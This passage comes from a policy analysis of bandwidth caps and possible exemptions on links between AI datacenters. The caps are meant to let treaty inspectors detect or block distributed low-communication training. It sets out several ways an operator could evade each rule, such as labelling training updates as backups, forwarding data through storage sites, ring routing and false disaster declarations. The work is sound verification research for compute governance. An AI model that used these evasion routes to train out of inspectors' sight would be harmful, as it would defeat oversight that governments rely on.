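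Google has made the most careful comparisons. Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, compared Decoupled DiLoCo with ordinary training on models of 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters. Eight groups of accelerators exchanged each part of the model every 24 steps. At 9 billion parameters, Decoupled DiLoCo scored slightly higher than ordinary training on text and about a point lower on images. In a separate test, using four bits per parameter instead of 16 raised the model's error by 0.09%, but using two bits raised it by 32%. The paper also cites a 2025 study by Acker and colleagues in which a version of DiLoCo did worse than ordinary training.

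*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard 2026) reports that Google also used the method to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions with 2 to 5 Gbps between them. The reported speed was more than 20 times what ordinary synchronization would have allowed, though the paper describes that comparison as somewhat contrived because nobody had reserved extra bandwidth for the ordinary method.

| System | Largest model trained | Steps between exchanges | Data exchanged | Quality compared with ordinary training |
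|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiLoCo (2023) | 400 million parameters | 500 | 500 times less | At 150 million: perplexity 15.02, against 15.30 |
| OpenDiLoCo (2024) | 1.1 billion | 500 in its main comparison | 500 times less in that comparison | At 150 million: perplexity 13.73, against 13.68 |
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 100 | One byte per parameter each time | No matched comparison |
| Streaming DiLoCo (2025) | 4 billion | 100 in its main example | Half a byte per parameter each time | Similar |
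| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 30 | Updates 146 times smaller | No matched comparison |
| Decoupled DiLoCo (2026) | 12 billion | 24 | Two bytes per parameter, or half a byte in one test | At 9 billion: text 68.0 against 67.8, images 55.3 against 56.2 |

All of these runs are small by the standards of the leading companies. Covenant-72B took about 5 × 10²³ operations, by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token. Lucid Computing's example of a frontier run takes 10²⁷, about 2,000 times as many, and nobody has published a low-communication run near that size. Meta is building AI links with five times the capacity of the loose cap, which suggests that large developers still consider frequent exchanges worth paying for.

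### The rate an exemption would have to stay below

If training continues during the exchange, the link has to carry this average rate:

rate = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ (steps between exchanges × seconds per step)

The table applies the formula to the trillion-parameter model, assuming 10-second steps. The low-communication rows use the intervals and compression from the runs above.

| Pattern of exchange | Data per exchange | Average rate | Lowest reference cap that allows it |
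|---|---|---|---|
| Every step, 16 bits (ordinary training) | 2 terabytes | 1.6 Tbps | Loose |
| Every 24 steps, 4 bits | 500 gigabytes | 17 Gbps | Middle |
| Every 100 steps, 8 bits | 1 terabyte | 8 Gbps | Middle |
| Every 500 steps, 16 bits | 2 terabytes | 3.2 Gbps | Middle |
| Every 30 steps, compressed as in Covenant-72B | 27 gigabytes | 0.7 Gbps | Tight |

The middle cap would therefore slow ordinary training 17-fold, but it allows about six times the bandwidth that the most demanding low-communication pattern needs. It would protect against low-communication training only if those methods fail at a trillion parameters. The tight cap would stop or slow every pattern except the most compressed one.

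On a link under the tight cap, an exemption that allowed another 17 Gbps for any purpose, on top of what the cap permits, would be enough for every low-communication training pattern in the table. The low estimate for Google's file copying alone is nearly twice that, at 31 Gbps per pair of sites. An exemption large enough for one large provider's routine copying would therefore also be large enough for these training patterns, unless another condition excluded training.

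The rates are approximate. Five-second steps would double them, and adding sites would also raise them. If n sites pass their updates around a ring, each link carries 2(n − 1)/n times as much data as it would with two sites, or 1.75 times as much for eight. The biggest uncertainty is whether the same compression would work on a model 14 times the size of Covenant-72B.

Reddy (2026), in *A Link Budget for Learning*, simulated training over 1,000 km of fiber to test how much compression it can tolerate. For a tiny model trained to completion, five bits per parameter reduced quality by 0.4%, four bits by 1.8%, and three bits by 5.2%. A language model with 70 million parameters did fine with one bit, but only early in training. Short tests can understate the loss, since the four-bit penalty grew from 1.8% after 40 exchanges to 86% after 640. Changing how the sites applied their updates removed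 this penalty.

Reddy also found that the tiny model could miss 2% of its exchanges with little or no loss, so a limit that occasionally delayed an update would do little to stop a training run. Fiber capacity would not be an obstacle either. At five bits per parameter, a single wavelength could carry the trillion-parameter update over that distance in about six seconds, and one pair of fibers in Meta's AI network carries 64 channels.

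### MIRI's test on four GPUs

Training that fits under a cap may still be visible to a monitor. Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested this in July 2026 on their two-machine prototype. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, first in the ordinary way and then with DiLoCo, where the machines exchanged data every 500 steps.

Ordinary training continuously sent about 2 gigabytes per second between the machines, for a total of more than 10 terabytes. DiLoCo cut the total to about 100 gigabytes and left the link idle most of the time, with occasional spikes of 0.15 to 0.20 gigabytes per second. Answering text queries used only about 10 kilobytes per second, so the spikes were at least 15,000 times higher, and an alarm set at 1 megabyte per second easily detected them. Image generation came closer to the alarm level, peaking at 700 kilobytes per second.

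The spikes stood out because the link carried almost nothing else. At 1.2 to 1.6 Gbps, they were roughly 1% of the 105 Gbps in the even estimate for Google's file copying between two sites. A trillion-parameter model would have much larger updates, but a monitor would still have to tell them apart from backups and file copies of the same size. The test is therefore good evidence for limits around chips that only answer queries, but much weaker evidence for limits on links between cloud datacenters. Sarbakysh and Moskvin also caution that they tried only a basic version of DiLoCo, with models that fit on one or two GPUs.

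### Lucid Computing's 350-fold slowdown

Lucid Computing estimates that its 1 Gbps cap on each rack would multiply the GPU time needed to train a new frontier model by at least 350. In its example, 32,000 GPUs could train a model with 60 trillion parameters in about three months without the cap, while 720,000 GPUs would need about four years under it. The company's central estimates are higher, at 1,000 to 10,000 times the normal GPU time.

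Lucid Computing develops verification systems, so it has an interest in the answer. This design is still untested, and the company used an AI research tool to produce the calculation. But it deliberately chose many assumptions that favor the violator, such as that no equipment fails and that accelerators never wait for one another.

The larger problem is that the estimate depends on racks too small to hold the model, so intermediate results for every token must cross the capped connections. The random router multiplies this traffic by at least 16, because most of the data arrives at the wrong rack. Complete copies of the model exchange data only occasionally, and that traffic is so small by comparison that Lucid Computing leaves it out of the low-communication estimate.

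Only that occasional exchange has to cross the link between whole sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that several sites of about 5,000 chips each could carry out a large training run together. One such site would fill 69 of Lucid Computing's racks and have about 940 terabytes of fast memory. The 60-trillion-parameter model needs 480 terabytes under the lower of the company's two memory assumptions. A trillion-parameter model needs only 8 to 16 terabytes, roughly what a single rack has.

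Training across sites would slow by far less than 350-fold. Suppose two sites train the trillion-parameter model, exchange 2 terabytes after every 500 steps (5,000 seconds of computing), and stop work during each exchange. At the middle cap, each exchange adds 160 seconds, or 3%. At the tight cap, it adds 16,000 seconds, so the run takes 4.2 times as long as the computing alone. If the sites sent only four bits per parameter, the run at the tight cap would take 1.8 times as long. These figures leave out any extra steps needed to make up for lost quality, which nobody has measured at this size.

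### Reinforcement learning

These figures are all for pretraining, the first phase, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and training reinforces the attempts that succeed. Most of the computation is inference, used to generate the attempts, so reinforcement learning needs less synchronization than pretraining for the same amount of computing. The sites that generate attempts still need updated weights periodically, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin leave open whether bandwidth limits would prevent this kind of training. A cap low enough to make pretraining impractical could still allow a good deal of reinforcement learning on existing models.

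## Exemptions based on what is connected or what is sent

Low-communication training needs so little bandwidth that an exemption for commercial traffic needs a further condition to exclude training. That condition could depend on the declared purpose of the traffic, the equipment at each end of the link, the data itself, or the company that operates the link. The exemption is meant to cover backups, replication, content distribution, AI queries, and moving old files to cheaper storage.

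### Labels that state a purpose

Google and Meta already label their backbone traffic by urgency. A law could require similar labels for purpose, such as "backup" or "AI query", and exempt traffic with commercial labels. This would preserve all five uses at any cap level and cost operators very little.

Inspectors could read the labels but would struggle to check them, because the operator's own software writes them and the data behind them is mostly encrypted. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, explain that modern operators encrypt their internal traffic, so it is already unreadable when it reaches the edge of a datacenter. An inspector there can see only how much data passes, when, and in which direction. An operator could label a training update as a backup, and the two would look the same from outside. Inspectors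 would therefore have to trust the operator not to use the link's whole capacity for training.

Arms inspectors have worked under similar restrictions. Scher and colleagues cite the 1987 INF Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union on intermediate-range missiles. Inspectors at former missile factories could weigh and scan vehicles as they left, but could not enter the factories. This was workable because missiles can be recognized by their size and weight, whereas encrypted data has no comparable identifying features.

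A label is still useful as a formal declaration because inspectors can test it by other means. If a site labels 500 terabytes a day as backups, the backup store at the other end should change by about that much. The employees who write the labeling software would also know if the labels were false. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, five of which include whistleblower protections.

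### Links to sites without accelerators

A law could instead exempt any link with no accelerators at one end. If an operator kept its accelerators apart from its disks and ordinary servers, all five uses could continue at full speed. Even AI queries could, because an ordinary server in one region could forward them to accelerators in another. The ten-region provider in the cost estimate has accelerators at every site, so the rule would save it nothing until it moved its storage to other buildings.

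The weakness is that data can be stored and forwarded, as with a cap that covers only links between accelerator sites. Accelerators could send an update to a neighboring storage site, which would forward it to accelerators in another region without using a capped link.

The rule therefore works only if the law also limits the connection between accelerators and storage. Exempting a link only when neither end has accelerators would partly solve this, because the short link to a storage site next door would stay under the cap. But an operator could then put the storage in the same building as the accelerators, so the law has to limit bandwidth into and out of the accelerators themselves. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would allow such limits on bandwidth between chips and their datacenter's network.

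The level of this limit is hard to choose. Lucid Computing's allowance of 1 Gbps per rack would add up to 100 Gbps at a site with 100 racks, several times what low-communication training needs, so the law would have to limit the accelerators as a group. By Lucid Computing's estimates for text, 100 racks need about 5 Gbps for incoming prompts and at most 1.6 Gbps for outgoing answers. Training has to send as much as it receives, so an outgoing limit of 1.6 Gbps would stop or slow every training pattern considered earlier except the most compressed one. At a site with 1,000 racks, the same calculation gives 16 Gbps for answers, which would barely slow even the most demanding of those patterns. The limit is therefore useful mainly at small sites, unless the law divides large ones into groups that cannot exchange data.

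### What the storage limit would cost

The closest published price is for monitoring equipment. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, estimates that devices to record all traffic between storage and accelerators would add 0.3–0.5% to the cost of a datacenter. For the ten-region provider, whose 1,000 racks cost $5.3–9 billion to build, that is roughly $16–45 million. A device that only limits speed should cost less than one that records content. But Cankaya notes that datacenter networks have no standard layout and that storage traffic sometimes shares switches with other traffic. Some operators would have to rewire before they could limit one kind of traffic without the other.

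The effect on customers would probably cost more than the equipment. Lucid Computing says its version of this limit would burden AI developers more than any other part of its design. Each rack may only receive requests and return answers. If a model needs to search the web or run a program, it has to send a request to software outside the rack, which does the work and returns the result as a new prompt. Lucid Computing expects this to be fairly easy for services that generate or classify text. It would be much harder for researchers who test their programs interactively, install software as they go, or read directly from a data store.

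Customers who rent accelerators to analyze their own data would lose the most. Reading a 50-terabyte dataset into a rack takes 4.6 days at 1 Gbps, compared with 17 minutes at 400 Gbps, an ordinary speed for one link in an AI datacenter. Storing the dataset in the rack would avoid the delay, but Lucid Computing wants operators to declare local storage and wants inspectors to cap it, because more storage makes forbidden training easier.

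Inspectors would also have to confirm that the exempt sites have no accelerators, which records alone can't show. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Hundreds of thousands to millions of the rest have no known owner. Satellites can reliably find AI datacenters that use more than 10 megawatts, but a large storage site may use that much power too, so inspectors would have to visit sites repeatedly. Koopmanschap and Barten also leave ordinary processors and consumer graphics cards out of their analysis, so a drafter would have to decide whether a building full of those counts as a site without accelerators.

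The inspectors would also have to trust the device that enforces the storage limit. Lucid Computing suggests installing two in a row, one made by each side, so that either could enforce the limit alone.

### Fingerprints of the data

A law could also exempt traffic whose contents pass a check. The secure gateway that Cankaya and colleagues proposed in June 2026 checks traffic without showing its contents to the inspectors. Devices called network taps sit on every cable between a datacenter and the outside world and compute a hash of all the data that passes. A hash is a short fingerprint that is always the same for the same data, but nobody can reconstruct the data from it.

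The inspectors receive only the hashes, and the operator keeps the data. Later the inspectors pick some hashes at random. The operator must put the matching data into a sealed verification facility, which repeats the AI computation and reports whether the result is the same.

Random checks can catch even a small amount of cheating. If a fraction f of the records is false, then k checks find at least one false record with this probability:

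chance of detection = 1 − (1 − f)^k

With 3,200 checks, inspectors have a 96% chance of catching an operator that misreports 0.1% of its records. On the ten-region provider's network, 0.1% of the traffic is 4.5 Gbps, which is enough for some low-communication training. Larger networks need more checks. On a network that carries as much as Google's file-copying service, the 17 Gbps that the most demanding low-communication pattern needs is 0.015% of the traffic, so inspectors would need about 21,000 checks to have the same chance. These figures assume that all records are the same size and that the facility recognizes every false one.

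That assumption is reasonable for AI queries, because the facility can give the recorded prompt to the model and check whether it produces the recorded answer. The facility can also easily check public content, such as a film or a software update, by comparing it with the published version.

Backups are much harder to check because there is no computation to repeat. The facility can confirm that a file matches its hash, but if a customer encrypted the file before uploading it, nobody else can tell whether it contains payroll records or a model update. The same is true of database copies and archived files. A content check would therefore allow exemptions for AI queries and public content, but for the other three uses only when customers let the facility decrypt their data.

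### Customer confidentiality

Many customers would refuse, because a hospital or a bank pays its cloud provider partly to keep other people away from its records, and a foreign government would be involved in this facility. Harack and colleagues call the general problem the transparency-security tradeoff: a country has to reveal something to show that it is complying, and may believe that doing so makes it less secure. They propose a datacenter that both sides have verified, which could run private checks for both. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* instead proposes doing the checking inside the monitored facility, so that no confidential data leaves it, even in encrypted form.

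Either arrangement could protect the data fairly well if it worked as designed. A passive splitter in the optical fiber would give the operator a copy of everything the taps send to the inspectors, so the operator could confirm that only hashes had left. Neither side would need to trust the other's chips, but both would have to trust the guards, cameras and inspections that ensure every cable goes through a tap.

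Cankaya's paper on taps points out that certain protected chips hide their encryption keys even from the company that owns the servers, so the operator could not decrypt that traffic if inspectors asked. The operator would also have to keep data for months after a customer had deleted it, even though EU privacy law gives people a right to have their personal data erased.

### The cost and maturity of the equipment

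Taps at the edge of a datacenter are cheap. Cankaya estimates that the main parts would cost $885,000 for a site with 200,000 GPUs, even if it sends 60 Tbps, a hundred times the expected traffic from AI queries. That is about 0.01% of the cost of the site.

Storing the evidence costs more. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would send out at most 1,260 petabytes of answers a year, and that the disks to store them would cost about €22.5 million. They consider this small for a cluster of that size, and better packaging of the data could reduce it by several orders of magnitude. Backups and file copies offer fewer such savings. The ten-region provider sends 49 petabytes a day between its sites, so at the same price, disks for a year of its traffic would cost about €320 million, and disks for thirty days would cost €26 million. The true cost would be lower because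 the provider already keeps many of the original files, but it would have to preserve the versions that customers later changed or deleted.

The equipment is less mature than the low prices suggest. Cankaya regards the processing as a solved engineering problem, and stock exchanges use similar taps. But *Network Traffic Hashing*, by the engineering firm Amodo Design, reports a test in which hashing the traffic on one 400 Gbps link took roughly a full server. The server kept up with packets of 1,500 bytes or more but fell behind on the smallest ones. A cheaper network processor reached only 162 Gbps. Amodo Design concluded that servers are unlikely to suit a system with 10,000 or more links, and that dedicated chips, which it had not yet tested, are probably necessary.

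This is less of an obstacle for links between datacenters, because there are fewer of these links. The ten-region provider has 90 one-way routes, and 90 servers would be a minor expense. But a single pair of fibers in Meta's AI network would need 128 servers for each direction.

The secure gateway as a whole is still a design. Its designers expect a small team could build a demonstration in a few months. A working system would take longer, and Harack and colleagues think verifying how datacenters are used would take a few years of serious effort.

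False alarms could be a bigger problem than speed. Cankaya acknowledges that a failed check could mean cheating, a software error, or a bit that flipped by accident. If inspectors dismissed failed checks, the checks would stop deterring anyone, and if they treated each one as a violation, the agreement would soon collapse. One critic argued in the discussion of an online version, *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute*, that a cheater could hide among the false alarms. The critic also thought repeating computations exactly would force operators to freeze much of their software, but later conceded that this is less of a burden for AI queries than for training.

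Another reader asked in the same discussion whether the system would rule out training across several datacenters, and proposed matching the hashes of data leaving one site with the hashes of data arriving at another. This would show that nothing had gone to an unmonitored site on the way, but not what the data was. Cankaya replied that links between datacenters would be hard to secure and carry an extreme amount of data. He suggested tapping many fibers and recording a random selection, so that the operator never knows which ones the inspectors are watching.

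### Approved models

Model weights are the easiest data to check because operators know about them in advance. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest loading models through a trusted server, which would confirm that each model is allowed before passing it to the accelerators.

If a regulator kept a list of hashes of approved models, the server would only have to compute one hash and look it up. For a 6-terabyte model, that takes about two minutes at 400 Gbps. The list would also be good at excluding training, because every training update is different. A 90-day run that synchronized every 500 steps would need approval for about 1,600 new files, while a provider that releases a few models a year would need only a few approvals.

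This exemption would remove the 13-hour delay in starting a model at a new site under the tight cap, but it wouldn't help the other commercial uses. It would be awkward for cloud providers whose customers adapt models, because each adapted model has its own hash. The trusted server would handle the most valuable files of several competing companies, so all of them would have to trust it, and it would be an attractive target for thieves.

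### Licenses for operators

A regulator could check the company instead of the traffic, and grant licenses that exempt named operators or named end uses from the cap. License holders could continue all five commercial uses without changes.

Of the eight proposals for AI agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, five include limits on bandwidth or delay, two would require companies that rent out computing power to check who their customers are, and two would license developers or users. Only two proposals combine a bandwidth limit with either of the other measures.

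To license a company for an exemption, inspectors would have to review its owners, customers and internal controls, and then trust it between reviews. This could work for a company that only stores files. But Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta run the largest commercial networks and also train large models. If one of them held a license, it could use its exempt links to train a model across several sites. If the license covered only certain end uses, inspectors would still need to tell a backup from a training update.

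Export controls offer a precedent. Since 2007 the US Commerce Department has approved some foreign companies as "validated end users", which can receive certain controlled goods without a separate license for each shipment. In 2024 it extended the program to datacenters that want AI chips. In 2020 the department put the Chinese chipmaker SMIC, one of the first five companies approved, on its list of restricted companies because of alleged ties to the Chinese military, which SMIC denied. The US Government Accountability Office had warned in 2008 that the department had no agreement with China on how to conduct inspection visits to approved companies.

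The wider record of export controls on AI chips is worse. The Center for a New American Security, a US research institute, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand of these chips into China in 2024. Known cases typically involve false statements about the buyer or destination, so they are better evidence against trusting declared end uses than against approving companies after a thorough review. An investigator can also find a smuggled chip years later and read its serial number, whereas a training update sent over an exempt link leaves no comparable evidence unless someone recorded it.

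### Exempting generously or refusing all exemptions

The rules differ in how much of the commercial loss they would prevent and how much training they would let through.

| Exemption | Commercial uses it saves | Whom inspectors must trust | What could still reach training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose labels | All five | The operator | The whole link |
| No accelerators, with a storage limit | All five for ordinary data, but AI queries only up to the storage limit | Whoever makes the limiting device, and whoever inspects the sites | The storage limit, about 1.6 Gbps out of a site with 100 racks |
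| Content checks | AI queries and public content, other uses if customers agree | Guards and the verification facility | Encrypted customer files, and whatever the random checks miss |
| Approved models | Model transfers only | The loading server | Very little |
| Operator licenses | All five, for license holders | The license holder | The whole link |

One reason to exempt generously is that the tight cap could cost the ten-region provider between $770 million and $3.4 billion a year, while taps and a month of stored evidence would cost it tens of millions. Governments are also more likely to accept a cheap system. Cankaya thinks verification should cost less than 10% as much as the equipment it monitors, and ideally less than 1%.

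An exemption doesn't have to be perfect, because a government that wants to stay in an agreement while secretly breaking it has to avoid detection every time. Even a moderate chance of being caught may be enough to deter it. Other safeguards would probably accompany the cap. Seven of the eight proposals include on-site inspectors, who might notice a large training run without looking at the links. No published low-communication training run comes close to the size of the largest models.

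Opponents of any exemption can point out that training needs little bandwidth. Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that an agreement must control any capacity large enough to violate it. By that standard, an unmonitored exemption of a few gigabits per second is too large. Under Harack and colleagues' worst-case assumption about training across distant sites, a large run can't be ruled out just because none has been published.

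A cap without exemptions is also much simpler to enforce. Inspectors only have to count bits, and as Sarbakysh and Moskvin note, traffic through the limiting device can stay encrypted, so customers would not have to reveal their files. Exemptions would give operators a reason to keep very fast links running between their sites. If a government later left the agreement, its companies could begin training across those links the same day.

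With no exemptions, the middle cap would be painful but survivable for the ten-region provider, and most low-communication training could still run. The tight cap would stop more of that training, but without exemptions it would also leave most cloud customers without an up-to-date backup in another region.

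## Exemptions based on how much is sent and when

Some exemptions can be enforced by measuring how much data is sent and when, without knowing what it contains. A law could give each link a monthly data allowance, permit short bursts above the cap, exempt one-way transfers, let extra data through after a compulsory delay, or lift the cap after a disaster. Designs for small groups of chips already include allowances, bursts and one-way rules. Nobody appears to have proposed a bandwidth cap with a compulsory delay or an emergency exemption, so the versions examined here are illustrative, as are all the figures for links between whole sites.

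The figures are based on the tight cap as the normal limit and on two sites training the trillion-parameter model for 90 days, with 2-terabyte updates and 10-second steps. The tight cap already allows 486 exchanges in that time, so the important number is how many more an exemption would add.

### A monthly allowance

In the published version, Sarbakysh and Moskvin set an alarm for more than 2 gigabytes in an hour, or about 1.4 terabytes a month. Daily backups at the 50-petabyte site from the disaster recovery example need roughly ten thousand times as much, because the site sends 500 terabytes of changes a day, or 15 petabytes a month.

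An allowance of that size, with no limit on speed, would suit most commercial traffic. A broadcaster could recall 200 terabytes of footage in minutes and use about 1% of the month's total. The provider would need to keep some of the allowance in reserve, or it might have to stop serving AI queries in the last days of the month. But restoring the whole site would use more than three months' allowance.

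Training would also fit within the allowance, which covers 22,500 exchanges over 90 days, or one every 35 steps. Lidin and colleagues report that Covenant-72B passed 110,000 steps with an exchange every 30, so it used far fewer, a little over 3,600. A trillion-parameter run that synchronized every 500 steps would need only 1 petabyte a month, which an operator could free by compressing its backups slightly better.

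A smaller allowance doesn't solve the problem. Limiting the run to 90 exchanges would require an allowance of 60 terabytes a month, less than a fifth of what the tight cap already permits. If 1% of a site's data changes each day, that is enough to back up a site of only about 200 terabytes.

Adding a speed limit to the allowance would help against the original DiLoCo method, which sends each update all at once. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* explains that this method reduces total traffic but not the peak rate. Streaming DiLoCo reduces both total traffic and the peak rate.

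### Short bursts above the cap

Lucid Computing averages its 1 Gbps limit over 60 seconds, so up to 7.5 gigabytes can cross at once if nothing else is sent in that minute. On a link between sites, this would let a burst of database writes through without queuing. Averaging would barely help training, because even the 27-gigabyte compressed update would take more than three minutes to send.

Longer bursts could carry backups. The switch that Scher and Thiergart suggest for loading models would open the full bandwidth once every 48 hours, or 45 times in 90 days, but they leave the length of each opening to future work. If a link between sites opened for 15 minutes at 10 Tbps, it could carry 1.1 petabytes, just enough for two days of changes at the 50-petabyte site. The backup would be up to two days old, and restoring the whole site would take all 45 openings.

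An exchange takes 1.6 seconds at that speed, so a training run could fit many into each opening. But exchanges a few seconds apart add little, because the sites have hardly trained between them, so only about 45 exchanges would be useful. The sites would then train separately for about 17,000 steps at a time. The longest interval that Douillard and colleagues tested was 2,000 steps.

A training run could easily follow a timetable. *AutoLoCo* (2026) describes a version of DiLoCo that varies the number of steps between exchanges during the run, and *Not Every Sync Is Safe* (2026) treats exchanges as events to schedule around customers' workloads. All of a site's links would also have to open at the same time. If ten links opened at different hours, an operator that forwarded data through other sites could have five openings a day.

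### One-way transfers

Scher and Thiergart also describe a one-way rule for chips inside a datacenter. When a model answers a query, data moves forward through its layers, while training also sends gradients back. A network that allowed only forward movement would permit queries and block training. Such a network would probably require custom equipment, and they consider it unclear how easily an operator could circumvent the restriction.

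The rule could exempt traffic from site A to site B and leave the return direction at 1 Gbps. Backups, archived files and published content mostly travel one way, so they could move at full speed. Synchronization requires traffic in both directions. Site B could receive A's update in seconds and average it with its own, but sending the result back would take 4.4 hours, so the two sites could synchronize no more often than the tight cap already allows.

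This version fails if there is a third site. If A may send to B, B to C, and C to A, every link is one-way but every update still reaches every site. Passing updates around such a ring is already a standard way to average them. To prevent this, the regulator would have to set directions for the whole network so that no route leads back to its starting point. This would be awkward for providers whose regions back each other up, because they would have to arrange the regions in a chain and add a storage site for the last region's backups.

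Even without loops, the rule would still allow reinforcement learning across sites. A training site could send fresh weights to other sites at full speed, and those sites could send back their attempts as text. Lucid Computing estimates that each rack would send 1 to 2 megabytes of text per second, so a 1 Gbps return link could carry the text from 60 to 125 racks.

### A 24-hour hold

A holding period would let any amount of data cross, as long as nobody could use it until a fixed time had passed. With a 24-hour hold, two sites could send each other updates every minute, but each update would arrive a day late. The hold would limit the number of successive exchanges, each building on the last. About 90 could take place in 90 days, or 45 if the sites sent their updates to a central server for averaging, because the data would then be held twice.

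Compression, extra fibers, and forwarding through other sites would not raise that number. A limit on speed or volume has none of these advantages.

The 90 exchanges are enough for some published experiments and far too few for others.

| Run | Model size | Exchanges | Time at one exchange a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiLoCo, every 1,000 steps | 150 million parameters | 64 | 64 days |
| DiLoCo, every 500 steps | 150 million | 128 | 128 days |
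| *OpenDiLoCo*, every 500 steps | 150 million | 176 | 176 days |
| Covenant-72B, every 30 steps | 72 billion | More than 3,600 | About 10 years |

Covenant-72B exchanged updates about 68 times a day, and the 10-billion-parameter INTELLECT-1 about 31 times. Lidin and colleagues say that INTELLECT-1's longer interval, 100 steps, reduced its performance somewhat. This suggests that exchanging updates only once every 8,640 steps would significantly reduce a large model's performance. But nobody has published a test of an interval that long at any model size, and in Rahman's model of training efficiency, efficiency falls only slowly as exchanges become rarer. A developer could also train for a year, which would allow 365 exchanges.

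The hold would not leave accelerators idle. *Eager Updates For Overlapped Communication and Computation in DiLoCo* (Kale, Douillard and Donchev, 2025) tested a method in which each site starts its next phase of training while its last update is still in transit. Applying the late updates in the simplest way hurt a 500-million-parameter model badly, raising its loss (a measure of prediction error) from 2.67 to 3.01. A better version has each site use its own new update immediately and add the others' when they arrive. A billion-parameter model trained this way reached a loss of 2.69, against 2.67 for ordinary training, and the gap shrank to 0.01 with ten times as much training text.

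In *LACCO*, Kopyshevskiy, Thérien and colleagues (2026) avoid late updates by keeping two versions of the model and training one while the update for the other is in transit. Their method did better than Kale and colleagues' method on models of up to half a billion parameters. The delay in Kale and colleagues' experiments lasted seconds, so the experiments show that training can continue during a hold but provide much less evidence about how good the model would be afterward.

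A 24-hour hold allows little more than the tight cap already does. The capped part of the link can carry a 2-terabyte update 5.4 times a day, and the held route adds only one more exchange. The held route becomes faster for updates of more than 10.8 terabytes, which take over a day to cross at 1 Gbps. At two bytes per parameter, an update that large means a model of more than 5.4 trillion parameters.

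The commercial effects would vary widely. Archiving would barely suffer, since nobody is waiting for the files. Netflix could load its servers a day earlier, as could a game publisher before a release. The 200 terabytes of old footage would arrive after one day instead of the 18 it takes at the tight cap, and a provider starting ten large models at a new site would wait one day instead of five and a half. Because chatbot users can't wait a day for an answer, live failover would end, except for whatever fit through the capped part of the link.

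Backups would always be a day behind, so a disaster could destroy a day of work. Holding the data in a sealed store at the destination instead of the origin would avoid most of that loss, because the inspectors could open the store early if the origin burned down. The store would need room for one day of traffic, which for the ten-region provider is 49 petabytes, or less than €1 million of disks at the price Cankaya and colleagues use. Both sides would have to trust the lock, but nobody would need to read the data.

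How much a hold restricts training depends heavily on its length. A one-hour hold would allow 2,160 exchanges in 90 days. It would not restrict training with an exchange every 500 steps, because 500 steps take 83 minutes. A one-week hold would allow about 12 exchanges, fewer than in any of the DiLoCo experiments, and would still be acceptable for many archives.

### Lifting the cap after a disaster

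Raising the cap to 10 Tbps would cut the time to restore a 50-petabyte site from years to 11 hours. But after a month under the tight cap, nearly all the changes made during that month would not have reached the backup, so they could not be restored.

The drone strikes on Amazon's Gulf datacenters show how hard it would be to lift a cap in time. Copying 50 petabytes out of the UAE would have taken 11 of the 17 hours between the first alert and the loss of a second zone, so the cap would have had to be lifted within six hours of the first alert. Almost five hours had passed before AWS mentioned an impact. Early on March 3, after the second zone had failed, Bloomberg Government's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reported AWS's first confirmation that drones had "directly struck" two sites in the UAE. An authority that waited for confirmation would have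 lifted the cap too late for anyone copying data out of the first two zones.

The operator is the obvious party to declare the emergency, since it is the first to know that a site has lost power. But it would also gain the most from a false alarm if it wanted to train a model. A host government might be slow to admit that an attack had succeeded, and an international body would probably need more than an hour to agree. The most workable arrangement may be to let the operator lift the cap itself and have inspectors visit afterwards, because a burned datacenter is hard to fake.

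A threat to a datacenter is harder to verify than physical damage. AWS advised all customers with servers in the Middle East to move to other regions, according to Fortune (2026), though many of those servers were still working. Bisnow's *Iranian Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers* quotes the company calling the region "unpredictable". If the exemption had required physical damage, those customers would have stayed under the cap until it was too late for some of them to move. Extending the exemption to threats would require a standard for how serious a threat must be.

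The emergency also had no clear end. Arab News' *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months* reports that AWS was still urging customers to migrate about two months after the strikes. If the cap had stayed suspended until AWS announced the permanent losses in September, an operator would have had more than six months of unrestricted bandwidth, twice the length of the 90-day training run.

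Lifting the cap only on links from damaged sites would not be enough either, because customers who could no longer reach their data had to restore it from remote backups, as Tom's Hardware reports. A restoration might run from a backup in Germany to new servers in India, so the law would have to lift the cap between two healthy sites, where accelerators could use the extra bandwidth. Limiting the volume to what the lost site held would not prevent this, because 50 petabytes is enough for 25,000 exchanges. It would be much safer to lift the cap only from the backup to the replacement and keep the return direction, which a restoration hardly needs, at 1 Gbps.

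### A combined scheme

A law could combine these rules with an exemption for sites without accelerators. One version would work like this:

- Links between two sites without accelerators have no cap. Elsewhere, each group of up to 100 racks connects to everything outside it, including storage, through a device that allows 5 Gbps in and 1.6 Gbps out. That is about what its text queries need.
- A site that mixes accelerators with ordinary servers stays under the tight cap on all its links, including those to edge sites. It may send more if the extra data waits 24 hours in a sealed store at the destination.
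- After an operator declares a disaster, the store opens at once. Data may also move above the cap in one direction, toward the replacement site, up to the amount that the lost site held. The lifting lasts two weeks, and inspectors must approve any extension.

The table calls a site "separated" if its operator has moved the accelerators into groups of their own, and "mixed" if it has not.

| Use | What it keeps | What it loses | Synchronization still possible |
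|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster recovery | Everything at separated sites. At mixed sites, current backups and fast restoration after a declaration | At mixed sites, large same-day restorations without a declared disaster | One held exchange a day at mixed sites, and one-way transfers of weights in an emergency |
| Replication | Everything at separated sites. At mixed sites, about six busy databases per link | At mixed sites, copying large files within 15 minutes | 486 full exchanges in 90 days over a mixed site's live 1 Gbps |
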